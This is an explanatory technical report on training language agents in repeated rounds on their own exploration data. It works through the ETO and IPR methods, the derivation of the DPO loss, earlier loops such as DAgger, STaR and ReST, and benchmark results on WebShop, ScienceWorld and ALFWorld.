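# Training language agents in repeated rounds on their own exploration data

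## What does it mean for an agent to train on its own exploration?

A language agent is a language model that acts step by step in an environment such as a website, a database or a simulated house. The model reads an instruction, writes an action, reads the environment's response and writes the next action, until the task ends or the steps run out. Developers usually start by training the agent to reproduce demonstrations, which are successful attempts by people, programs or a stronger model. Exploration adds a second source of data, the agent's own attempts at the tasks. The environment scores these attempts, and the developers turn the scored attempts into training data and update the model. The updated model then collects the data for the next pass. Each pass is called a round, though papers also use "iteration" or "cycle".

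Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, and they show only what a competent actor does. The agent's own attempts are easier to collect and contain the mistakes this particular agent makes. Repeating the training over several rounds is harder. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, this way, and its scores rose for one or two rounds, depending on the environment, and later fell.

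### One purchase, two attempts

WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online shop built from real Amazon listings. An agent gets a shopping request, searches, clicks through product pages and buys something. In an example from Song and colleagues, the request is for a hair growth treatment "in the color 3pc" for less than 40 dollars. The agent searched for those words, opened a set of hair creams at $15.99 and clicked "buy now". It never clicked the 3pc option, writing in its reasoning that the product was already a three-piece set. The purchase scored 0.5 out of 1. After further training on pairs of better and worse attempts, the agent opened the same product, clicked "3pcs", bought it and scored 1.0.

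A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the instruction, every action and every page returned. The environment gives each finished attempt a single number, its outcome reward, which was 0.5 for one purchase and 1.0 for the other. If a person had made the second purchase as a demonstration, its record would be an expert trajectory. The agent's policy is a probability distribution over its next action, given what has happened so far. On the product page, the policy put some probability on "buy now", some on "3pcs" and the rest on other text. Training shifts probability among these options.

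WebShop computes its reward by formula:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + [\text{price within limit}]}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the price is low enough and 0 otherwise. Attributes are properties, such as "waterproof", that the shop stores for each product but does not show to the agent. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ reduces the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as plant-based meat instead of butter. Every request has at least one attribute, so by this formula a purchase that misses the request's only option but is otherwise perfect still earns at least two thirds. Song and colleagues attribute the 0.5 to the missed option and give no breakdown. Either something else also lowered the reward or their scoring differs in some detail, and we can't tell which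 from the reward alone. A training method that uses only outcome rewards has the same difficulty working out what affected the reward of each trajectory.

### The probability of a trajectory

Write $u$ for the instruction, $a_t$ for the agent's action at step $t$ and $o_t$ for the environment's reply. A trajectory with $n$ actions is then $e = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$. A policy $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ gives it the probability

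$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid u) \times \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid u, a_1, o_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(a_n \mid u, a_1, \dots, o_{n-1}).$$

The probability of the 0.5 purchase is the probabilities of the search, the click on the product and the click on "buy now" multiplied together. If the policy gives these actions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the trajectory has probability 0.43. If training then lowers the last one to 0.2, the trajectory's probability drops to 0.14. Longer trajectories can have low probability even when each action is likely, since fourteen actions at 0.9 each multiply out to only 0.23.

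The shop's pages appear in this formula only to the right of the conditioning bar, as things the agent has read. The full probability of the record would also include the probability of each page given each click, but that does not depend on $\theta$, so training cannot change it. In practice, developers join the whole trajectory into one text and mask the instruction and the environment's replies, so the loss counts only the tokens the agent wrote. Without the mask, much of the training would teach the model to predict web pages.

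Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which on expert trajectories also goes by the name of behavioural cloning, raises these probabilities directly. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) gives the loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(e_i \mid u_i),$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the expert trajectories and $u_i$ is the instruction that goes with $e_i$. Taking the logarithm turns each trajectory's product into a sum, one term per action. Direct preference optimization, the loss behind most of the methods to come, uses the same trajectory probabilities but compares a better attempt with a worse one.

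In the common ReAct format, the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each command, such as a click, and Song and colleagues count that reasoning as part of the action. Training therefore applies to the reasoning too, including the mistaken thought about the three-piece set.

### Changing the weights or changing what the model reads

Researchers use "self-improvement" and "self-evolving" for two different things. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from earlier tasks, describes an agent's behaviour as sampling an output $y$ from $P(y \mid C, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $C$ is its context, including the prompt, stored memories, skills and the code around the model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change $\theta$, while many recent methods keep $\theta$ fixed and change $C$. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) divides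 the methods that change $C$ into those that rewrite the agent's prompt or code and those that build up a store of notes or skills for later runs.

PILOT (AllSpark Team, *PILOT in the Loop*, 2026) keeps its model frozen while a supervising copy of the model writes skills and memories for later runs. PILOT's best observed pass rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks still rose from 66.3% to 80.9% over 20 iterations.

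This report covers loops that change the model's weights, rather than only its prompts or memory. The two kinds can overlap. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists P²O, a method that alternates between improving prompts and training the policy, then distils the gains from the prompts into the weights. The distinction still matters in practice because weight changes are harder to undo. A developer who finds a bad note in a memory file can delete it, but a weight update has no comparable part to remove. It can also alter behaviour on tasks that weren't part of the training, so the sure way to reverse it is to restore an earlier copy of the model.

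### The three test environments

Much of the evidence comes from WebShop and two other text environments, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. The table gives the versions that Song and colleagues used.

| Environment | Outcome reward | Training tasks | Seen test tasks | Unseen test tasks | Average turns in an expert trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0 to 1, with partial credit | 1,938 | 200 | none | 4.9 |
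| ScienceWorld | 0 to 1, by subgoals reached | 1,483 | 194 | 241 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | 0 or 1 | 3,321 | 140 | 134 | 10.1 |

The full WebShop has 1.18 million products and 12,087 requests from crowd workers. Papers report either the average reward, often multiplied by 100, or the success rate, which counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. The two can differ widely. The human experts whom Yao and colleagues recruited had an average reward of 82.1 out of 100 but a success rate of 59.6%.

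*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates primary-school science in ten connected locations. One of its 30 tasks is to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, which the agent can do by wiring the fork into a circuit with a light bulb. Each task has 2 to 15 optional subgoals on top of the required ones, so an agent that gets halfway earns partial credit. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of a household simulator with six types of chore, such as heating an object and putting it in its place. It gives no partial credit, so a failed attempt that came within one action of success gets the same reward in training as one that never left the first room.

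"Seen" and "unseen" mean different things in the two environments that have both. In ALFWorld, a seen task takes place in a room from the training set with the objects rearranged, and an unseen task takes place in a new room. In ScienceWorld, the novelty comes from the materials, so an agent that trained on boiling water may have to boil lead. Song and colleagues use ScienceWorld's original development set as their seen test and its original test set as the unseen one. But Wang and colleagues report putting new substances, animals and plants into both sets, so the "seen" tasks probably include some novelty too. The sets are also small enough that one task changes the seen score in ALFWorld by 0.7 percentage points.

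The expert trajectories come from different sources. ScienceWorld includes hand-coded programs that solve every task. WebShop and ALFWorld provide some human demonstrations. For WebShop, Song and colleagues also added GPT-4 attempts that scored above 0.7, so an "expert" trajectory there can end in an imperfect purchase.

### From DAgger to ReST

The idea of training a learner on situations it gets itself into is older than language agents. A learner that only imitates an expert trains on the situations the expert gets into. Once it errs, it reaches situations its data never covered, where it is likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In each round, the current policy acts, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with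 the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger then trains a new policy on the labelled data from all rounds so far. At the end, it returns the policy that did best on validation data. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

Shridhar and colleagues trained ALFWorld's original text agent with DAgger, then moved it to the visual simulator. There it completed 19% of seen tasks, compared with 6% for an identical agent trained to copy the same number of demonstrations. DAgger requires an expert to be available in every round.

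Expert iteration needs no outside expert. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied it to the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to generate positions. A tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations, then finds a stronger move for each position. The method trains a new apprentice to imitate the search's moves in those positions, and the better apprentice then guides a better search. The basic version discards its data after each iteration, while an "online" version pools the data from all iterations. Anthony and colleagues point out that the online version would be the same as DAgger if the expert did not improve.

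With language models, checking the answer can substitute for search and takes less computation. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model generates written reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset, and the method keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer. For the questions the model got wrong, the method supplies the answer as a hint, asks for reasoning again and keeps any that reaches the right answer, with the hint removed. Each round of training starts from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting. A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

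*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) studied machine translation, where a sentence can have several correct translations. Its "Grow" step samples many translations from the current policy and scores them with a learned reward model. Its "Improve" step fine-tunes the policy on the translations that score above a threshold. The Improve step repeats on the same batch with a rising threshold before the next Grow step. The original human translations stay in the training mix to limit how far the policy drifts. On a German–English benchmark, the average score rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. Those scores come from the same kind of reward model that did the filtering, though human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified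 the scheme for mathematics and code to one generation step and one training step per iteration, and filtered samples with a right-or-wrong check.

*ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov et al., 2023) added an environment that responds to the model's actions, which these earlier language-model loops lacked, by training an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The agent generates whole multi-step trajectories, another model ranks the candidate outputs at each step, and fine-tuning uses the top-ranked ones, with no labels for whether the final answer was right. After two rounds, a small fine-tuned model did about as well on hard multi-part questions as the large prompted model used at the start, which had roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

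Since STaR, the filter has kept successful attempts and dropped the rest. Agent papers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which adds the agent's own successful trajectories to the expert ones. Zelikman and colleagues found that without the hints, their loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because failures gave it nothing to learn from. A strict filter would discard the purchase that scored 0.5, along with the evidence of what the agent does wrong on a product page. ETO, the method of Song and colleagues, keeps such an attempt and pairs it with a better one for the same request.

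## What happens in one round of exploration and preference training?

Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO) dates from March 2024. Song and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which newer models overtook long ago, but researchers still use preference training on whole trajectories. For example, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same loss.

### The algorithm

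1. **Clone the experts.** The developers fine-tune the language model on the expert trajectories, passing through the data three times.
2. **Explore.** The cloned agent attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the attempt.
3. **Build pairs.** For each task, the developers compare the attempt's reward with the expert trajectory's. The higher-scoring trajectory becomes the better half of a preference pair. If the rewards are equal, the task contributes no pair.
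4. **Train.** The agent trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), with a frozen copy of the cloned agent as the reference model.
5. **Reset.** The trained agent becomes the new explorer, a frozen copy of it becomes the new reference model, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The agent explores the same tasks that the expert trajectories cover, so each attempt can be compared with an expert trajectory for the same task. This limits the data to at most 1,938 pairs per round in WebShop. In ALFWorld, where the reward is 0 or 1, only the tasks that the agent fails produce a pair, so a better agent produces fewer pairs.

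When the agent scores higher than one of WebShop's imperfect expert demonstrations, the agent's attempt becomes the preferred one in the pair. Each pair records only which attempt earned the higher reward, not by how much, so a purchase that scored 0.5 and one that scored 0 count as equally bad when each is paired with a perfect purchase.

In Song and colleagues' released code, each stored pair has one prompt and two continuations, one "chosen" and one "rejected", each of which can run over many turns. Preference training uses a learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the rate for cloning, and, like cloning, makes three passes through the data. They ran two rounds in WebShop and ScienceWorld and one in ALFWorld, the points at which scores stopped rising.

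### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from an ordinary reinforcement learning objective. For an instruction $u$, we want a policy $\pi$ whose trajectories $e$ earn high reward $r(u,e)$ without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u)}\big[r(u,e)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid u)\big).$$

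The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)}$ over trajectories drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

Maximising this directly means sampling new trajectories throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid that. Writing out the KL term and rearranging turns the objective into

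$$\beta \log Z(u) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid u)\big), \qquad \pi^*(e \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\, e^{\,r(u,e)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(u)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\,e^{r(u,e)/\beta}$ over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. $Z(u)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$, which makes the KL term zero. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting multiplies the odds of a trajectory with reward 1 against one with reward 0 by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

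Nobody can compute $Z(u)$, because there are far too many possible trajectories. But we can solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(u,e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u).$$

The other ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. It gives the probability that $e_w$ beats $e_l$ as $\sigma\big(r(u,e_w) - r(u,e_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Only the difference in rewards matters, and both trajectories answer the same instruction, so the two $\beta \log Z(u)$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded comparisons gives the DPO loss. For a single pair it is

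$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right]\right).$$

Each log ratio is a sum over the agent's own actions, because the environment's replies drop out here as they do in cloning.

### Does the derivation hold over many turns?

Rafailov and colleagues wrote their derivation for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that it fails for agents. They apply the formula for the optimal policy to each action separately, which gives every state its own $Z$. Two trajectories that pass through different states then have different $Z$s, which don't cancel.

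Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work through the multi-step problem from the last action back to the first, and the separate terms do appear. But if the environment always gives the same reply to the same history, neighbouring terms cancel along the trajectory. The only one left belongs to the instruction, which both trajectories share, so the result is exactly the loss above. If the environment's replies are random, an extra term remains, and it grows with how much those replies can change the agent's prospects. The formula for $\pi^*$ makes trajectories with lucky replies more likely, but an agent controls only its actions, not the replies.

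Shi and colleagues' objection therefore applies to an agent that talks to human customers, whose answers vary. It is weaker for WebShop, where the same search should bring up the same products. Their replacement loss, DMPO, gives more weight to early actions and corrects for differences in trajectory length. In their own tests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, DMPO scored 70.1 in WebShop against 69.8 for ETO, and 61.7 against 61.1 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The only sizeable difference was on seen ScienceWorld tasks, where DMPO scored 72.4 and ETO scored 68.5.

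### A worked example

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, ETO's setting for WebShop and ScienceWorld. At the start of a round, the agent and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$ for every pair. The table shows two ways training might change the log probabilities, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm).

| | Change for the better trajectory | Change for the worse trajectory | $\beta$ × gap | Loss |
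|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better one rises | +2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

A gain of 2 nats makes the better trajectory about 7 times as likely. This is possible only if its probability started below 0.14, and trajectories that include written reasoning usually start far lower. A drop of 5 nats makes it about 150 times less likely. The training loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap, which is 10 nats in each.

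The gradient shows how hard training pushes at each point:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta \Delta)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in nats. The weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.27 by the time the gap reaches 10, so training eases off on pairs that it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

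Both trajectories can become less likely, even though the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the better one and only the second term lowers the worse one. This can happen because the two trajectories share the model's weights, and lowering the probability of one piece of text also lowers that of text that resembles it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement and reproduce it in experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. When they trained two smaller models to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses,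 and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues predict a bigger drop when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links the drop to similar answers and finds that it occurs on test prompts as well as training pairs. Two attempts at the same shopping request often share a search, a product and much of the reasoning, which suggests agents are at risk. But these experiments used short answers and chat data, and longer trajectories may behave differently.

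Suppose the two hair-cream purchases formed a pair. Both begin with the same thought and the same search. This identical text adds the same amount to both log ratios, so it cancels. Next, both agents open the right product, but after slightly different reasoning. From that reasoning onward, the terms no longer cancel exactly, so training pushes the probability of the correct click up in one trajectory and down in the other. Song and colleagues list this among ETO's limitations, since it treats a failed attempt as wrong from the start. A variant that compared single steps scored lower in their tests.

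### What $\beta$ does and doesn't limit

In the derivation, $\beta$ determines how far the policy should move. For rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has a gap of exactly 10 nats, which both cases in the table have reached. For the purchases that scored 1.0 and 0.5, the optimal gap would be 5 nats. But the loss at 10 nats is still 0.313, and further training would lower the loss by widening the gap.

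This happens because of how ETO labels its pairs. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model expects the better trajectory to win 73% of comparisons, but ETO picks the winner by reward, so the better trajectory always wins. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that when one item always wins, the model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing item zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. They propose a squared loss, IPO, that has a finite target for the reward difference.

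Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that training can set each response's probability separately and that no response appears in more than one pair. Under those assumptions, a larger $\beta$ slows the approach to the extreme solution but doesn't change where training ends up. Some policies that minimise the loss put almost all their probability on responses that aren't in the data. A real network can't adjust each trajectory independently, so the result shows what the loss permits but doesn't predict what training will produce. It does mean that much of the restraint in ETO comes from the low learning rate and the fixed number of passes. Song and colleagues' claim that the loss directly maximises the final reward is therefore too strong.

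Resetting the reference model loosens the limit further. If a second round adds another 10 nats to the gap on the same pair, the total gap from the cloned agent is 20 nats, but the loss counts only the latest 10. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a choice between two goals. Keeping the original reference model holds the agent near its starting point in every round, while replacing it each round lets the agent move any distance in small steps, which amounts to maximising the reward with no penalty. In their experiments on mathematics with a code interpreter, replacing the reference model gave better scores on problems like those in training. They cite earlier work in which a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model helped to preserve skills outside the training tasks.

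### The results for Llama-2-7B

The table gives average reward × 100, which in ALFWorld equals the success rate. For "Best of 10", the cloned agent tries each test task ten times, and only the highest reward counts.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
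| SFT, best of 10 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| ETO's gain over SFT, in points | 4.3 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.2 |

Song and colleagues describe the WebShop gain as 8%, but the scores in their table rise from 63.1 to 67.4, a relative increase of 6.8%. Stating the gain in points (4.3) is safer.

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from cloning. ETO's largest gain was on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to find an animal and put it in a yellow box. The cloned agent reasoned that a finger painting was not the target, but selected it anyway and scored 0. The agent trained with ETO went outside, picked up a frog egg and scored 1. Across the seen ScienceWorld tasks, the ETO agent also collected its rewards in fewer steps, and in a few cases finished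 sooner than the hand-coded solution.

RFT, which trains only on successes, gained 0.5 points in WebShop and 1.3 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that comparing successes with failures is essential. That is plausible, since an agent's own successes mostly repeat what it can already do. But RFT seems to have had one pass of exploration, while ETO had two rounds in both environments, so the two methods weren't tested on quite equal terms.

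Some of ETO's gains are small enough that chance could explain them. On the unseen ALFWorld set, ETO solved 97 of 134 tasks and the cloned agent solved 90. In WebShop, the share of perfect purchases rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, which is 9 more out of 200. The table gives only one score per cell, with no range of error. Taken together, the results are stronger evidence for ETO. It beat cloning on all five test sets, and it also beat cloning with two other base models. With Llama-2-13B, it gained 4.4 points in WebShop and 11.0 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. With Mistral-7B, it gained 6.1 and 10.3.

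Shi and colleagues reran both methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. ETO gained 6.7 points over cloning in WebShop but only 5.1 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, less than half the original gain. Their cloned agent scored 56.8 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, while Song and colleagues' had scored 67.4. That difference between two laboratories using the same recipe is larger than four of the five gains in the table. Before the comparison, Shi and colleagues had removed losing attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words. Agents apparently learn little from such attempts, since those trained with Shi and colleagues' own DMPO loss scored 66.6 in WebShop with the attempts left in and 70.1 without them, and 61.9 rather than 72.4 on seen ScienceWorld tasks.

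Later work has surpassed these scores. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025), ETO on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.5 across the three environments, compared with 69.4 for the five Llama-2-7B scores above. Online reinforcement learning, which collects new attempts for almost every update, has scored much higher. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) lists one such method, HGPO, at 95.2% in ALFWorld and at a success rate of 79.3% in WebShop. The base models and test tasks differ from ETO's, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much the training methods alone contributed. Recent work also explores more. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) makes eight attempts at each task in an update, while ETO made one per round.

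### ETO without expert trajectories

Song and colleagues also tried ETO without demonstrations. They skipped the cloning stage and had the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt each WebShop task repeatedly, with enough randomness that the attempts differed. They then paired higher-reward attempts with lower-reward attempts at the same task.

| Training in WebShop | Average reward × 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
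| ETO alone | 12.5 |
| RFT alone | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |
| Cloned experts, for comparison | 63.1 |
| Cloned experts, then ETO | 67.4 |

ETO alone made the agent worse. In standard ETO, an expert trajectory provides a good example for every task. Here, both attempts in a pair come from a model that rarely shops well, so the "better" one may be a purchase that scored 0.2, paired with one that scored 0. The loss depends only on how likely the two attempts are relative to each other, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the worse one drops by a larger factor. The freed probability can then go to actions that are no better.

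The formula for the optimal policy supports the same conclusion, since it only reweights what the reference model already does. If the reference model produces a billion worthless attempts for every perfect purchase, perfect purchases will still be rare after being reweighted by a factor of 22,000. The agent is also unlikely to make a perfect purchase while exploring, and if it doesn't, no preference pair will contain one.

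RFT doesn't have this weakness, because supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the successful attempts, and its objective doesn't reward lowering the probability of something else. RFT raised the agent's score from 17.9 to 48.4. Rafailov and colleagues had given similar advice for chatbots. They recommended using a fine-tuned model as the reference and, if there isn't one, first training on the preferred answers. Running RFT before ETO does roughly that with the agent's own successes.

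This was one test on one small model, and Song and colleagues don't report trying other settings for it. Gentler settings fixed a similar collapse in their step-level variant, so the drop to 12.5 may be partly due to the learning rate. The 36-point gap between ETO alone and RFT alone is much harder to explain away. ETO's 2.8-point gain after RFT is a weaker result, and the combination still scored 11.9 points below plain cloning.

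WebShop was the easiest of the three environments for this test because it gives partial credit, and the untuned model could already earn some. In ALFWorld, the same model scored 0 on every test task. If it did equally badly in training, every comparison would be a tie, so ETO would have no preference pairs and RFT would have no successful trajectories to train on. Online reinforcement learning can have the same problem. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), Llama 3.2 models could not produce valid trajectories during training, so the researchers first trained them on a collection of agent data.

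## How can training find the step that went wrong?

A failed attempt usually contains many reasonable actions. The agent that bought the hair cream without choosing "3pc" had searched for sensible words and opened the right product before its visible mistake. The outcome reward doesn't show which of the agent's actions to change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

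DPO on whole trajectories makes no attempt to solve it. A trajectory's log probability is a sum over its actions, so the gradient for the losing trajectory splits up too:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_l \mid u) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

The loss weights every term in this sum equally. If a ScienceWorld attempt goes wrong at its twelfth action, training penalizes the eleven good actions before it as much as the mistake.

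The damage is limited, partly because any identical opening that the two trajectories share cancels out. A good action that the agent uses often will also appear in winning trajectories, so the upward and downward pushes on it should roughly balance over many pairs. A real mistake appears mostly in losing trajectories, so its pushes don't balance in this way. But this averaging takes many pairs, and ETO collects at most one per task in each round.

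### ETO's step-level variant

Song and colleagues tried to locate mistakes more precisely. For each step $t$ of an expert trajectory, they replayed the expert's first $t-1$ actions and then let the agent finish the task. They paired the agent's action at step $t$ with the expert's, and the action that led to the higher final reward was the winner. Both actions follow the same history, so nothing before step $t$ enters the loss.

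| Pairs used in training | Learning rate | $\beta$ | WebShop reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloned agent) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps, gentler settings | $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 64.3 |

At the standard settings, the step-level agent scored 8.3, worse than the 17.9 that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored with no further training. A learning rate ten times lower and a larger $\beta$ prevented the collapse, but the agent's final score was then about the same as its starting score.

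Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong too often. Suppose the agent types a good search at step 1 but picks the wrong size at step 4. The attempt ends with a low reward, so this variant marks the search as the mistake. It puts all the blame on one action that may have been fine, whereas training on whole-trajectory pairs spreads the blame over every action.

The shape of the loss probably made wrong labels more harmful. A gap of 10 nats between two whole trajectories can come from small changes in the probabilities of many actions, but the same gap between two single actions requires a large change in at least one of them. The variant can also produce a pair for every step, which in WebShop gives up to five times as many pairs per task and more updates at the same learning rate. Song and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

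### Estimating a step's value by sampling

Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR), the method of *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, followed in June 2024. It uses the same replay of expert actions but judges each step by several continuations instead of one. The value of an action is the average outcome reward that a fixed agent, the scorer, would earn by carrying on from there. Sampling gives an estimate:

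$$r_s(s_t, a_t) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_o\big(u, e^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment, $r_o$ is the outcome reward and $e^{(1)}, \dots, e^{(N)}$ are trajectories that share the history up to and including $a_t$. IPR uses $N = 5$. The scorer is a frozen copy of the cloned agent, which samples its actions with some randomness so that the continuations differ. The last action of a trajectory needs no estimate, because the environment has already scored the result.

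A round of IPR goes like this:

1. For each step $t$ of each expert trajectory, the current agent takes over after the expert's first $t-1$ actions and finishes the task.
2. The scorer estimates the value of the expert's action at step $t$ and of the agent's action.
3. The method counts the agent's action as an error if its value is lower by more than a threshold $\tau$ and the agent's attempt also ended with a lower reward than the expert's.
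4. Each error gives a preference pair. The rest of the expert trajectory from step $t$ wins, the rest of the agent's attempt loses, and both follow the same history.
5. The agent trains on these step pairs, on ordinary whole-trajectory pairs and on the winning trajectories themselves. The updated agent then starts the next round.

One of the paper's WebShop tasks is to buy a small purple bike tank top for men, with a classic fit, for under 50 dollars. An agent trained with ETO opened the first search result, which was a striped dress shirt. It chose purple and small, bought the shirt and scored 0. An agent trained with IPR ran the same search, but opened a motorcycle tank top further down the page and scored 1.0. The next table uses invented rewards for the continuations to show how IPR could value the two clicks.

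| Action after the search | Rewards of five continuations | Step value |
|---|---|---|
| Open the tank top | 1.0, 1.0, 0.75, 1.0, 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Open the dress shirt | 0, 0, 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.15 |

In the third continuation from the dress shirt, the scorer goes back to the results and buys the tank top with one detail wrong. The values differ by 0.75, far more than WebShop's threshold of 0.01, and the shirt purchase earned less than the expert's, so IPR records an error at this click. The step pair doesn't affect the search, which is part of the shared history. The credit problem is smaller than before but remains, because the losing half still contains everything the agent did after opening the shirt, including choosing purple and small, which the customer had asked for.

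### How accurate are the step values?

Five samples give only a rough average. In ALFWorld, where each continuation scores 0 or 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the expert's action needs at least three more successes out of five than the agent's. If both actions led to success half the time, this would happen by chance about once in twenty comparisons. WebShop's threshold is much looser, at 0.01. If the continuations' rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated gap between two equally good actions would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the threshold would remove little except ties. The requirement that the agent's attempt end with a lower reward probably filters out more comparisons there.

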